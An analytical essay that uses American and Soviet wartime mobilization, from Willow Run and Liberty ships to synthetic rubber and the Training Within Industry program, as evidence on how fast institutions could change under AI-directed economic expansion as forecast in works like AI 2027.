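# Wartime mobilization and emergency programs as evidence of how fast institutions can move

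## What a record of fast action can show about speed limits

In wars and other emergencies, governments and firms have sometimes done work in months that normally takes years. The best-known cases are American industry's switch to making weapons in the Second World War, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine program of 2020. People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence have recently begun using these cases as evidence about how fast factories, laws and habits could change if machines did much of the planning.

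In *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form released in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI systems overtake human researchers and then rebuild the economy with robots. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who worked on the forecast, recalls in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that Ford's Willow Run plant was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government asked for it. The forecasters reason that if "1940s bureaucrats" needed three years, a superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, could do it in one. Alexander doubts this, though he admits that he has only "vague heuristics" to set against his colleagues' work.

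Alexander explains Willow Run's speed by nearly unlimited money, nearly unlimited government support, talented managers and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories. He then argues that superintelligent AIs could get all of these. Even if they could, matching the conditions of the 1940s is a reason to expect the work to take three years, as it did then. Expecting it to take one year requires the further claim that about two of those three years went on delays that more intelligence would have removed. Testing that claim requires finding out what people were waiting for during the project, because the total time alone can't settle it.

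### Existence proofs and upper bounds

A case of fast action shows that a speed is possible, but not whether anyone could go faster. An upper bound is a much stronger claim, that nobody can exceed a given speed under stated conditions. Denain and Rivière (2026) keep these claims separate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, which compares surges in the output of tanks, planes, rubber, shells and drones. They conclude that such growth is "physically achievable", and add that the cases do not show whether or how production could grow faster.

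A record of fast action shows that institutions can move at least that fast. It shows that they can't move faster only if three more premises hold. The first is that the people involved were trying about as hard as people can. The second is that physical or human limits held them back, rather than a bad rule, a mistake or a gap in knowledge that somebody else might fix. The third is that those limits still apply.

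The premise about effort looks safest for the world wars, though it is debatable even there. Denain and Rivière point out that a wartime government can redirect whole industries by command, which no ordinary boom can match. But they add that robots able to replace a large share of manual labor might create a demand far larger in economic terms than any in their table. Outside emergencies, the premise usually fails. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* describes a robot company that had working hardware but had not spread everywhere six years later, partly because the margins were thin. We can learn little about speed limits from that company's growth, because nobody had much reason to make it grow as fast as possible.

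Comparing places that have the same technology helps show what held people back. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new robot factory takes six to nine months in China, if money is no constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Since steel and concrete behave the same way in both, the Western figure cannot be a physical minimum, and the Chinese figure might not be one either.

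Alexander suggests another test for a speed limit, in a passage about whether an AI could be more persuasive than any human. If nature capped running speed at fifteen miles an hour, he writes, many athletes would bunch up at fifteen. A lone record-holder far ahead of the field suggests that the cap is higher still. One can apply this test to wartime production by comparing doubling times. If output multiplies by *m* each year, the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln *m*. American fighter production was growing 1.25-fold a year before the wartime surge and 2.8-fold during it, so its doubling time fell from about 37 months to about 8. Soviet tank output during the war doubled about every 13 months, and American synthetic rubber about every 5½. These doubling times don't bunch together, but this is weak evidence against a common ceiling, because the products differed and so did their starting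 points, with rubber starting near zero, where doubling is easy.

### Where the time goes

Delays come from four sources, and an emergency acts on each of them differently.

- Physical or biological processes take time however badly people want the result. Concrete has to set, and a vaccine trial has to wait until enough volunteers have caught the disease.
- Knowledge may be missing. Nobody yet knows how to make the thing, and only experiments will tell.
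- Skill and coordination may be scarce. The method exists, but too few people have mastered it, or the parts and the workers fail to turn up in the right order.
- Someone may have to consent, or a procedure may impose a wait. This covers procedural delay (time spent on reviews, consultations, permits and lawsuits, as opposed to doing the work) and also the slower business of persuading a legislature or a public to act at all.

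In practice, physical delays can be hard to tell apart from administrative ones. A machine that arrives late looks like a physical delay even if the order reached the supplier late.

How much a delay matters depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, which sets the shortest possible total time. In a hypothetical factory project, design takes four months and a permit takes six, and the two can proceed at the same time. Construction takes eight months and cannot start until both are done. The machine tools take twelve months to arrive once the design is finished, and installing and testing them in the finished building takes three more. The critical path runs through design, tools and installation, and takes nineteen months, so abolishing the permit would save no time. If the toolmaker halved the delivery time, the project would finish only two months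 sooner, because the critical path would then run through the permit and construction. Abolishing the permit would now save another two months, so the same rule can begin to delay a project when other steps speed up.

It is hard to say how much any single rule delayed action in an emergency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how society might cope with very rapid technical change, gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. A possible reason is that the agency must announce such meetings at least fifteen days ahead, which is about half of the gap. The rule could have delayed the meeting by up to two weeks if reviewers finished early, but not at all if they needed that time to read the data.

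Engineers' schedules show the same thing in more detail. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, asked whether the United States could feed itself if every crop died, using factories that grow edible bacteria on natural gas. With Synonym Bio, a company that finances and develops biological manufacturing, he drew up a schedule for one large plant:

| | First plant of its kind | Repeat of an earlier plant |
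|---|---|---|
| Normal schedule | almost 50 months | about 42 months |
| Emergency schedule | 28.8 months | 22.4 months |

Dropping permits and hurrying negotiations saved little time. Most of the total went to engineering, ordering the large equipment, construction, testing and starting up the plant part by part. Richards reached the emergency figures only by assuming that these steps could be shortened too, and he calls the assumptions aggressive, especially if the country had to build more than 700 plants at once. Stored food would last about 22 months if the disaster struck at the worst time of year. Nobody has tested these estimates in a crisis, but they suggest that having built one such plant before saves roughly six to eight months on the next.

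Emergencies also differ in how much slack they start with, meaning idle workers, plants or materials. The United States still had millions of unemployed in 1940, so it could make its first gains by putting idle people to work. A busy economy has to take workers and machines away from other products. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, expects car factories to carry the first wave of a robot boom, and growth to become much slower once those factories are in use and manufacturers must build new ones. The growth rate in the early months of a mobilization is therefore a poor guide to the rate later on.

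### What the clock measures, and whose clock

How long a project took depends on when the count begins and ends. It can begin with the first warning of danger, the decision to act, the release of funds or groundbreaking. Denain and Rivière report that Tesla's factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. Willow Run took three years, counted from the government's request to the production of a bomber an hour. These figures don't show that Tesla was four or five times faster, because Tesla's count leaves out whatever came before groundbreaking and stops well short of full output.

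Energy scholars have disagreed about how quickly a society can change its main energy source. *The history and politics of energy transitions*, a working paper, describes one camp that holds that such changes take an extremely long time and another that holds that many took between a few years and a decade or so. The paper finds both partly right. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, attribute much of the contrast to differences in how scholars define and measure transitions.

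In emergencies, the choice of start date also determines which delays are counted. Counting from the funding leaves out most of the time people spent ignoring the warning or arguing about it, so agreement will look easier to reach than it was. That start date may be right for measuring how fast a factory can be built, but to measure how fast a society can respond to a new danger, the count should start from the first warning, and the result will usually be much longer.

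Emergency programs become famous because they worked, while those that ran late or delivered after the crisis had passed attract fewer books. This bias doesn't matter for showing that a given speed is possible, since one true case is enough. For a forecast of how a typical crash program will go, the bias is severe, because nobody has counted the failures. Someone looking for an upper bound on speed wants the extreme cases, but has to worry about whether the stories are accurate. For example, *AI 2027* cites in its footnotes a claim by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centers in about a tenth of the usual time. Huang was praising a customer, and *AI 2027* takes the claim "with a massive grain of salt", which seems right.

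The famous cases also tend to involve mass-producing something engineers already know how to make. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Four Ways to Scale Up*, argues that ventures grow fast when they repeat a standard module, and that one-off designs, which are very common, grow slowly. Aircraft and cargo ships fit the module pattern, unlike a new court system. For invention, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) puts the historical norm at twenty years between a scientific discovery and the technology that uses it. Invention can move faster than that, as it did when the first atomic test came about six and a half years after the discovery of fission.

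It is harder to tell how fast habits can change. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who argue that AI will spread as slowly as earlier technologies did, examined about fifty uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, such as criminal risk scores. Most still used decades-old statistical methods, and they see concern for safety as a major reason. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that they looked at the most cautious users, while the boldest ones set the pace. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. Both observations can be true, which suggests that habits don't all change at the same speed. Individuals changed theirs in a couple of years, while the institutions around them did not.

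### A ceiling or a floor

Two opposed readings of the wartime record come out of all this.

On one reading, total war is as close as history comes to an experiment in maximum effort. Governments had money, legal power, a frightened public and a deadline set by the enemy. Even so, the bomber plant took three years, and American synthetic rubber took four to grow from almost nothing into an industry. Societies with weaker motives should expect to move more slowly, and better technology will not help much where people are the source of the delay. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this last point by comparing a world where technology moves ten times faster and people do not to one where everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert F. Kennedy, looking back on the Cuban missile crisis, thought that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have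 been "filled with far more risks". A president can always decide in an afternoon, but Kennedy was worried about the quality of the decision. The limit on this reading is therefore how fast people can decide at a given standard of care. Narayanan and Kapoor add that some knowledge comes only from experiments on people and organizations, and that societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly.

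On the other reading, wartime speed is a minimum, because the officials and managers of 1942 worked with paper files and telephones, and institutions with far better help should be faster. *AI 2027* models its robot boom on the wartime conversion, "except faster because superintelligences are directing and managing the whole process". It acknowledges that no country has ever converted assembly lines that fast, but argues that an AI could make this possible by talking every worker through every step by phone while tracking each part from each supplier. Todd guesses that superintelligent help would make a build-up two to ten times faster than the fastest in history. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

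*AI 2027* describes a mechanism that acts mainly on scarce skill and coordination, but it identifies the bottleneck as physical: people must buy and assemble equipment, and machines take time to make and move. Perfect management could cut delays caused by late orders, wrong parts and idle crews, but not the rest of the time, at least until better machines replaced the old ones. The case for one year instead of three therefore depends on how much of the time at plants like Willow Run was lost to such delays.

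A record of fast action shows that institutions can move at least that fast in a new case only if the new case shares the conditions that made the speed possible. In the 1940s, those conditions included a public willing to accept controls for the sake of winning. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, when the robot build-up begins in early 2028, most American voters want AI to stop.

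## Converting American industry to war production, 1940 to 1944

In 1939 the United States Army had fewer than 200,000 men, and soldiers on exercises carried broomsticks instead of rifles. By late 1943 American industry was making nearly as many munitions as all the other countries in the war combined. Gropman (1996) reports these facts in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* but does not consider them a miracle, because the country had abundant raw materials, a large skilled workforce and two oceans protecting its factories from enemy bombers. He thinks better organization would have armed it sooner. If he is right, the wartime record understates how fast institutions could have moved even then.

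### From the fall of France to the peak

Serious rearmament began with the German attack on France and the Low Countries. In May 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000 planes a year. American factories had made 921 warplanes in 1939, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*. In the second half of 1940 Congress voted $10.5 billion for munitions contracts, nine times what the Army and Navy together had spent in fiscal year 1937.

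Weapons followed more slowly. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, calculates that barely 5 percent of American defense spending between 1940 and the end of the war came before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Only one in twelve of the planes came before the attack. Manufacturers preferred selling to civilians, who had money again after the Depression. In July 1941 Leon Henderson, the official in charge of price controls, ordered a cut in future car production. The industrialists in a rival agency objected, Roosevelt gave them the authority instead, and the cuts took effect only on 30 November, a week before Pearl Harbor. The last civilian car left the assembly line on 10 February 1942, nine weeks after the attack.

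The table gives output of all kinds of aircraft, and military purchases as a share of GDP. The GDP shares are rounded from the national accounts.

| Year | Aircraft built | Annual production multiplier | Military share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 5,900 | | 1% |
| 1940 | 13,000 | 2.2 | 2% |
| 1941 | 26,000 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 1942 | 48,000 | 1.8 | 31% |
| 1943 | 86,000 | 1.8 | about 40% |
| 1944 | 96,000 | 1.1 | about 40% |

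Aircraft production had its fastest percentage growth before the United States entered the war, when output was still small and British and French orders paid for much of the expansion. But counting planes understates the growth, because heavy bombers replaced trainers and light aircraft. Brian Potter's essay *How to Build 300,000 Airplanes in Five Years* (2024) gives a 64-fold rise in the total weight of aircraft produced between 1939 and 1944, while the number of planes rose about 16-fold, so the average plane became about four times heavier. Measured by weight, output doubled six times in five years, or once every ten months.

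Munitions output as a whole peaked in November 1943, seven months before the Normandy landings.

### Paying for factories and dividing up the steel

Firms had been left with idle plants after the First World War, and in 1940 they did not want to build arms factories for a war that might not come. Congress first tried tax relief. According to *Roosevelt Builds the Arsenal* (Correll, 2013), firms could now deduct the cost of a new war plant over five years instead of sixteen. The Senate Finance Committee approved the measure by eleven votes to ten. Tax relief often wasn't enough, so the government paid for factories itself. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lending agency created during the Depression, set up a subsidiary that bought buildings and machines and leased them to manufacturers. According to Field's estimates, government-owned capital in manufacturing equaled 8 percent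 of private capital in 1941 and 50 percent in 1944.

The next obstacle was setting prices, because peacetime law required competitive bidding, which was slow, and nobody could bid sensibly on a bomber that no one had yet mass-produced. Congress let the services negotiate prices from July 1940, although some bidding continued into 1942. For new products, the services mostly used cost-plus-a-fixed-fee contracts. If the Army Air Forces and a manufacturer agreed on an estimated cost of $200,000 a plane and a fee of 4 percent, the government paid the actual cost of each plane plus a fee of $8,000, even if the cost differed from the estimate. Work could begin before anyone knew the cost, but the firm gained little by keeping it down. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, note that officials renegotiated many contracts afterwards, saving about $3 billion,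 and that a supplier who performed well could expect more orders.

The government had to decide who got steel, because money alone could not settle it. From August 1939 Roosevelt created one supervisory agency after another, usually without the power to overrule the Army, the Navy or the other agencies. The War Production Board, which he set up in January 1942 under Donald Nelson, a Sears executive, had more formal power. It could compel any firm to accept war orders, and it controlled raw materials. But Nelson left purchasing to the Army and Navy, and they ordered more than the country could make. Gropman describes locomotive plants that switched to tanks when the Allies needed locomotives more, and new factories that had no prospect of getting the materials they needed to run.

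At first, officials handled shortages by ranking orders, with A-1 as the top rating. When too many orders had it, they introduced A-1-a, then a scale running down to A-1-j, and then an AA band above them all. But a ranking contains no quantities. If the mills can roll 100 tons and the top-rated orders total 150, some of those orders go unfilled, and nobody knows in advance which ones. The services also did not know how much they needed. The Army and Navy Munitions Board estimated that a four-million-man army would need 25,000 tons of copper for its first two years of war, but the requirement turned out to be nearly a million tons.

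In 1942 three economists at the War Production Board, Simon Kuznets, Robert Nathan and Stacy May, added up the military's production goals and compared the total with what the economy could produce. Kuznets had done much to invent national income accounting, which made the calculation possible. They concluded that the goals for 1942 and 1943 could not be met. They also warned that trying to meet them would reduce output, because steel would go into factories that were left unfinished, and tanks would sit idle for lack of parts. General Brehon Somervell, who ran Army supply, recommended that their reports be "carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men". After an angry meeting in October, the Joint Chiefs of Staff cut the program for 1943 from about $93 billion to $80 billion.

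The economists Nathan and Kuznets were right that industry would miss Roosevelt's aircraft targets for 1942 and 1943. He asked for 60,000 planes in 1942 and 125,000 in 1943, and got 48,000 and 86,000. But they underestimated what industry could do over a longer period. Ilzetzki (2023) notes in *Learning by Necessity* that they had also thought Roosevelt's 1940 goal of 50,000 planes was beyond the country's capacity, and that industry made nearly twice that many in 1944 alone. They were able economists with the best data available, so their error is a reason to distrust confident estimates of what an economy can do several years ahead.

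The Controlled Materials Plan, which the War Production Board announced in November 1942, allotted materials by quantity instead of ranking orders. Each manufacturer listed how much steel, copper and aluminum one unit of its product required. Subcontractors sent their lists to the main contractor, who added his own needs and sent the total to the agency buying the goods, such as the War Department. The agency worked out the needs of its whole program and filed a claim with the board. Every quarter the board compared the claims with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. The agency divided this among its contractors, who passed shares down to their suppliers. An agency that ordered too many tanks now used up its own allotment of steel instead of reducing the supply for other agencies.

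The plan took full effect only in the third quarter of 1943. In May of that year, nearly four years after the first mobilization board met, Roosevelt gave one official, James Byrnes, the authority to settle disputes between agencies. So most of the growth in output took place before Washington had a working system for directing it. With enough money and capable firms, production could grow very fast even under bad central administration. A better-run program might have gone faster, as Gropman believes, but nobody has shown by how much.

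### A bomber plant, a cargo ship and a new kind of rubber

Ford planned the Willow Run plant, west of Detroit, in early 1941 and broke ground that spring. The plant produced its first complete B-24 bomber in the autumn of 1942 but had built only a few dozen by the end of the year, and critics called it "Will It Run".

Ford's carmaking habits caused some of the trouble. Workers fitting a steel car fender could enlarge a hole by hand until the parts lined up. General Aviation News' *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020) recounts that engineers from Convair, which had designed the bomber, had to explain that nobody could do this with aluminum aircraft parts. Ford also had to find and train tens of thousands of workers, while the Army kept changing the plane. Correll counts 575 major design changes in the first year, any of which could stop a line full of machines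 built to make one exact part. Eventually, the line built a basic bomber without interruption, and mechanics at separate modification centers made the changes to the finished planes.

The plant reached its goal of a bomber an hour by 1944. Correll puts its best month at 500 planes, while Vintage Wings' *Manufacturing Victory* gives 650 and also says the plant built one an hour in two shifts. At that pace, two eight-hour shifts a day would produce about 480 planes in a thirty-day month, so the lower figure looks closer. Even so, the traditional aircraft companies built more than 70 percent of the country's military planes.

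Better management could probably have saved some of Willow Run's three years. The mistakes with aluminum look avoidable, since Convair's engineers already knew not to make them, and the modification centers could have opened earlier. The design changes would have been harder to avoid, because many of them came from what crews learned in combat, which no planner could have known in 1941.

The Liberty ship was based on a British design for a plain cargo ship. British shipbuilders brought the plans to the United States in September 1940, with authority to order sixty ships, according to Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler’s Blockade*. American yards adapted the design. They kept its old-fashioned steam engine, which many firms could make, and welded large sections on the ground before lifting them into place. The yards were new, and a yard at Richmond, California, finished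 some ships before its own construction was complete.

The first Liberty ships took about eight months from keel laying to delivery. By 1943 the average was about six weeks, a fivefold improvement in two years, sustained across many yards that built more than 2,700 ships. These averages are better evidence than the famous record set by the *Robert E. Peary*, which one of Henry Kaiser's Richmond yards launched in November 1942, four days and fifteen and a half hours after laying the keel. That launch was a publicity stunt for which workers had assembled huge sections beforehand, and the ship still needed several more days of fitting out.

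Of the three, synthetic rubber was the closest to a new industry. By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all American imports of natural rubber, and the country produced practically none of its own, as Field recounts in *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*. Many people had foreseen the danger, and the choices were to stockpile rubber, grow guayule (a desert shrub that yields it) or make it from chemicals. German firms already made rubber from butadiene and styrene on a large scale, and American companies had related patents and small plants. But before Pearl Harbor the government had ordered synthetic capacity for only a small fraction of what the country used.

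Oil companies and farm-state politicians spent part of the following months arguing over whether to make butadiene from petroleum or from grain alcohol. In September 1942, a committee under the financier Bernard Baruch settled on both and told the government to stop changing its plans. Output of synthetic rubber rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to 22,000 in 1942, roughly 230,000 in 1943 and more than 700,000 in 1944. Companies pooled their patents, and the government owned most of the plants. Building the industry took two to three years from Pearl Harbor, or about four from the first serious warnings in 1940.

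### Learning curves and the productivity dispute

Falling labor requirements helped the aircraft plants and shipyards raise output faster than they hired. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer who later headed American aircraft production during the war, had described the pattern in 1936:

hours for unit *n* = hours for the first unit × *n*^(−*b*)

Here *n* is the number of units the plant has made so far, and *b* measures how fast hours fall. Each time cumulative output doubles, the hours per unit fall to 2^(−*b*) of what they were, or about 80 percent when *b* is 0.32. If the first bomber takes 100,000 hours of labor, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000, the thousandth about 10,800 and the two-thousandth about 8,700. The second plane takes 20,000 fewer hours than the first, but doubling output from a thousand planes to two thousand lowers the hours per plane by only about 2,200.

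If experience causes the savings, a crash program partly speeds itself up, because rapid production brings experience sooner. Economists have argued for decades about whether it does, and Liberty ships were long a favorite example. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives records of the yards' spending on buildings and equipment. Including that spending substantially changed estimates of the learning rate, and Lafond and colleagues interpret his work as showing that most of the gain in labor productivity came from added capital. He also found that part of the gain came from lowering quality, and some hulls cracked.

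Lafond and colleagues tried to separate the effect of experience from that of other improvements over time. This is normally very difficult because output of a successful product tends to grow steadily, so cumulative production rises as time passes. Low costs also attract customers, so higher output can be a result of lower costs as well as a cause. During the war, however, orders rose and fell with military needs. Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armored car peaked at 400 in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, yet the hours per car kept falling. The researchers assembled monthly labor records for 152 ships, aircraft and vehicles, cost figures for 523 military products, and price indexes for the War Department's branches. About two-thirds of the fall in labor hours was associated with experience and one-third with the passage of time. For costs and prices, the passage of time accounted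 for somewhat more than half of the decline.

Producing faster can speed up only the gains that come from experience. It is unclear whether the other gains could also be sped up, because Lafond and colleagues could not identify what caused them. In the labor data, these other gains exceeded 2 percent a month, far above normal technical progress, so they probably include the effects of new machinery and other products of the war effort, which still more effort might have hastened.

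Ilzetzki used monthly reports from aircraft plants to study whether pressure itself made them more productive. Because the military sent orders to plants it expected to do well, he looked at changes in demand for a whole class of aircraft. When strategy called for more bombers, demand rose at every bomber plant, regardless of its efficiency. A 1 percent rise in demand raised the average plant's productivity by about a third of a percent, and productivity grew 60 to 100 percent more in plants that were already running close to capacity. Under pressure, managers switched from building planes almost by hand to using assembly lines, gave work to subcontractors and tried to reduce absenteeism. They could presumably have done these things earlier, but had less reason to.

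However, Field found that American manufacturing as a whole became less productive. Total factor productivity, the output from a given combination of labor and capital, grew by about 3 percent a year from 1929 to 1941 but fell by 1.4 percent a year from 1941 to 1948. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) reports that it fell by 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945, a total of nearly a fifth.

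These results can be reconciled, because Ilzetzki and Lafond's group followed individual products while Field looked at a sector that kept changing what it made. Field imagines an economy that builds only heavy bombers. Costs fall steadily over a run of B-24s. Then the plant stops, replaces its machines and starts on B-29s, whose costs begin much higher and also fall. Each run shows progress, but the factory may be no more productive at the end than at the start. Factories also hoarded scarce materials and had to stop and restart production when parts ran out.

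Field's case is weakest on measurement. A B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24, but there was no market to show whether it was worth three times as much, so statisticians have to judge. Field notes that the economist Robert Gordon remains unpersuaded. Comparing 1941 with 1948 avoids pricing bombers, but it mixes the effects of the war with those of three years of peace. Field's case still seems to me the better account of the sector as a whole, because such drastic changes of product would probably waste labor and machines. If Field is right, the country got its weapons quickly mainly by moving more people and equipment into making them, and learning on each assembly line offset only part of the disruption.

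### What the speed depended on

Economic slack left by the Depression helped mobilization in 1940, but sources disagree about how long it lasted. Gropman reports five million unemployed at the end of 1941, while Ilzetzki describes an economy close to full employment by then. Part of the difference depends on whether people on government work relief count as unemployed. Either way, slack cannot explain the whole mobilization, since about 95 percent of the spending was still to come. From 1942 the war industries increasingly had to take workers and metal from civilian production, or draw in people who had not been looking for jobs.

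Existing designs probably mattered more than is commonly thought. Correll points out that most of the planes the Army flew in the war were already in production by Pearl Harbor. The Liberty ship was based on a British freighter, and the rubber plants scaled up known chemistry. Engineers still had to work out how to make these things in quantity, but they rarely had to wait for an invention.

Factories needed machine tools, the lathes, presses and milling machines that cut and shape metal, before they could make munitions, so a shortage of tools could hold up production. A 1941 survey of the aircraft industry found that machine tools were its worst shortage. The United States had a dense network of firms that could make more, and their shipments rose from about $200 million in 1939 to about $1.3 billion in 1942. Shipments then declined while munitions output was still climbing, as one would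 expect if the tools had to come first. A country without such an industry would have had to build one or import the machines, and few countries had any to sell in wartime.

The guaranteed buyer is the condition governments could most easily reproduce. The federal government paid for plants, covered costs and bought nearly everything the factories made, so firms did not have to wait to see if demand would last. Peacetime preparation also helped. The Army had surveyed thousands of factories in the 1920s and 1930s, and more than 90 percent of the ordnance contracts it negotiated during the war went to firms on its lists.

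The Soviet Union converted quickly without spare capacity or safety from attack. After the German invasion in 1941, it moved more than 1,500 large factories east by rail and lost much of its coal and steel regions. In 1942 it made about as many tanks as the United States, some 24,000, while producing roughly a tenth as much steel. It had planned for conversion before the war and concentrated on a few simple models, and the state could send workers and materials wherever it chose. Soviet civilians went hungry to make this possible. In the United States, consumer spending rose during the war, which Gropman says happened in no other country that fought.

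## Training workers, supervisors and pilots in wartime

*Management and Skilled Supervision*, a pamphlet for factory managers issued by the U.S. War Manpower Commission in June 1944, estimated that over twenty million people were working in important jobs that were fairly new to them. Many were women or farm workers who had never been inside a factory. An apprentice machinist usually took about four years to learn the trade, longer than the United States spent at war. Employers therefore redesigned the work so that beginners had much less to learn.

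### Splitting a craft into single operations

In 1940 the government was short of about 350 precision lens grinders, who traditionally needed five years to learn the trade. Training time then fell to less than four months, according to a summary of the official record by AllAboutLean, a website on manufacturing methods. The shorter training covered only part of the trade. A master grinder could perform about twenty operations, and planners proposed teaching beginners the fourteen easier ones and leaving the most difficult to the existing experts, as the management blog post *How to Quickly Multiply Skilled Workers* explains. They also noticed that success in each operation depended on a few critical points, so instructors could concentrate on those.

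Shipyards and aircraft plants both divided their work into tasks that a beginner could learn without mastering a whole trade. Yards assembled large sections of a ship on the ground, where they could turn the pieces so that welders worked facing downward, the easiest position. A beginner could learn that weld in a few weeks, without learning to weld overhead or read a ship's plans. In aircraft plants, one worker drove rivets while a partner held a steel bar behind the metal, and neither needed to know how to build a wing.

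In 1941, the Wright company expected to need 10,000 workers at its new engine plant in Lockland, Ohio, where most of the machining had to be accurate to two ten-thousandths of an inch. Wright could not find enough craftsmen, so it broke their jobs into single machine operations, according to the Office of Production Management's *Meeting the Need for Skilled Workers in a New Airplane Engine Plant*. Recruits spent one week on blueprints, shop mathematics and measuring instruments, and three weeks on the machine they would run. They then worked beside an experienced operator for six to eight weeks. The instruction sheet for drilling and finishing one hole had 24 steps, and the instructor had to explain why dirt on the part would matter.

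Wright expected to turn a high-school graduate into a machine operator in ten to twelve weeks. Staffing the machine shop would take a year, because it needed 5,200 beginners and the courses were to supply 100 a week. The plan also relied heavily on Wright's older factories, which supplied about 350 supervisors and other key people, along with a few craftsmen to make tools and fixtures. Fifteen young men spent eight weeks at the company's plant in Paterson, New Jersey, learning to make foundry cores before teaching others in Ohio. But Paterson had grown from 2,900 workers to 18,000 in five years, and promotions had drained some departments so badly that managers sometimes had to stop promoting people.

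In 1943 a Senate committee under Harry Truman reported that Lockland had been delivering defective engines that inspectors had approved. It is hard to tell how much hasty training contributed to this failure of inspection.

Some of the peacetime delay came from hiring rather than training. According to *The BNY in the Inter-War Era Labor History*, a history of the Brooklyn Navy Yard, before the war public agencies could spend most of a year gathering and testing applicants. During the war, much of the shipyard work was done by people nobody would have considered capable of it earlier.

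### Courses in schools and colleges

In June 1940, the month France surrendered, Congress voted $15 million to open vocational schools for short summer courses. Planners at first wanted mainly to refresh the skills of unemployed people who had trained or worked before, according to an article published by the Social Security Administration. These people were a particularly useful reserve because refreshing an old skill is quicker than teaching a new one. Annual funding later passed $100 million, as Techniques' *Answering the Call* (2002) reports, and roughly seven million people had taken the courses by 1945. Beginners' courses were short, so they mostly prepared people for single-skill jobs, according to *Federal Aids to Training, with Special Reference to the Transportation Industry*, a government guide for transport companies.

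Employers also did a great deal of training. Officials in Washington spent much of 1942 arguing over who should control manpower and took little action, but this hardly slowed production because companies kept hiring and training people.

For technical work, colleges gave free courses under a program that became known as Engineering, Science, and Management War Training. The courses ranged from engineering drawing to the X-ray analysis of metals and lasted from a few weeks to several months. Most required only a high-school education, though some advanced courses required one to four years of college. According to the U.S. Office of Education's wartime bulletin *Engineering, Science, and Management War Training*, about 450,000 people enrolled in 1941–42, at a cost of about $44 each. By June 1945, nearly 1.8 million had enrolled at 227 colleges and universities. The program could teach an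 engineer a new specialty or prepare an assistant to take over routine calculations, but the Office of Education warned that it could not fit a four-year curriculum into a few months.

From 1942 most medical schools taught all year round, without a summer vacation. They kept nearly all of their curriculum and fit four academic years of about nine months each into three calendar years. They could not shorten the course further this way because they had no vacations left to cut. Hospitals also cut internships from twelve months to nine, so new doctors got less practice.

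### Training Within Industry

A factory full of beginners needs supervisors who can teach, and many wartime supervisors were themselves newly promoted. The government created Training Within Industry (TWI) in August 1940 to help them. Its staff, many of them on loan from private companies, began by advising plants individually. They soon had more requests than they could handle and switched to standard courses, as Huntzinger recounts in *The Roots of Lean*. Job Instruction taught supervisors how to train a new worker, Job Methods how to improve the way people did a task, and Job Relations how to lead people and settle grievances. Each course trained a group of ten supervisors in five sessions totaling ten hours.

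Job Instruction taught supervisors to break a job into steps and identify the points that determined whether it was done right. The supervisor then put the worker at ease, demonstrated one step at a time, and had the worker do the job while explaining those points back. Finally, the supervisor let the worker continue alone, with frequent checks. Supervisors spent most of the ten-hour course practicing on problems from their own departments. One steel company told the War Manpower Commission that learning to run an overhead crane now took about one week instead of six.

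TWI reached so many plants by training trainers. A new trainer needed about a week's preparation and then taught strictly from a manual. According to Citizendium's *Training within industry*, 400 staff members prepared 23,000 trainers, who taught everyone else. By the time TWI closed in September 1945, it had issued 1,750,650 certificates in 16,511 plants and unions, so each trainer had to teach only about eight groups of ten on average. Huntzinger's breakdown by course shows that just over a million of the certificates were for Job Instruction. People who completed several courses received several certificates, so the number of people trained was smaller.

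At the end of the war, 86 percent of the plants that sent in results reported production gains of at least 25 percent. These figures are weak evidence of the training's effect, because the plants had chosen to take part, assessed their own results and made many other changes in the meantime.

Bianchi and Giorcelli (2021), in *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, made a better comparison by tracing all 11,575 war contractors that applied for the training. Only 6,056 received any, because TWI ran short of instructors. Each instructor could teach only one course and worked in one of 364 small areas, usually for a single round of applications. The training a firm received therefore depended largely on who had volunteered nearby. Bianchi and Giorcelli compared trained and untrained firms in the same county and industry that had applied on the same date. They followed the firms'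 accounts from five years before the training to ten years after it, and found that the two groups had followed the same trends before the training.

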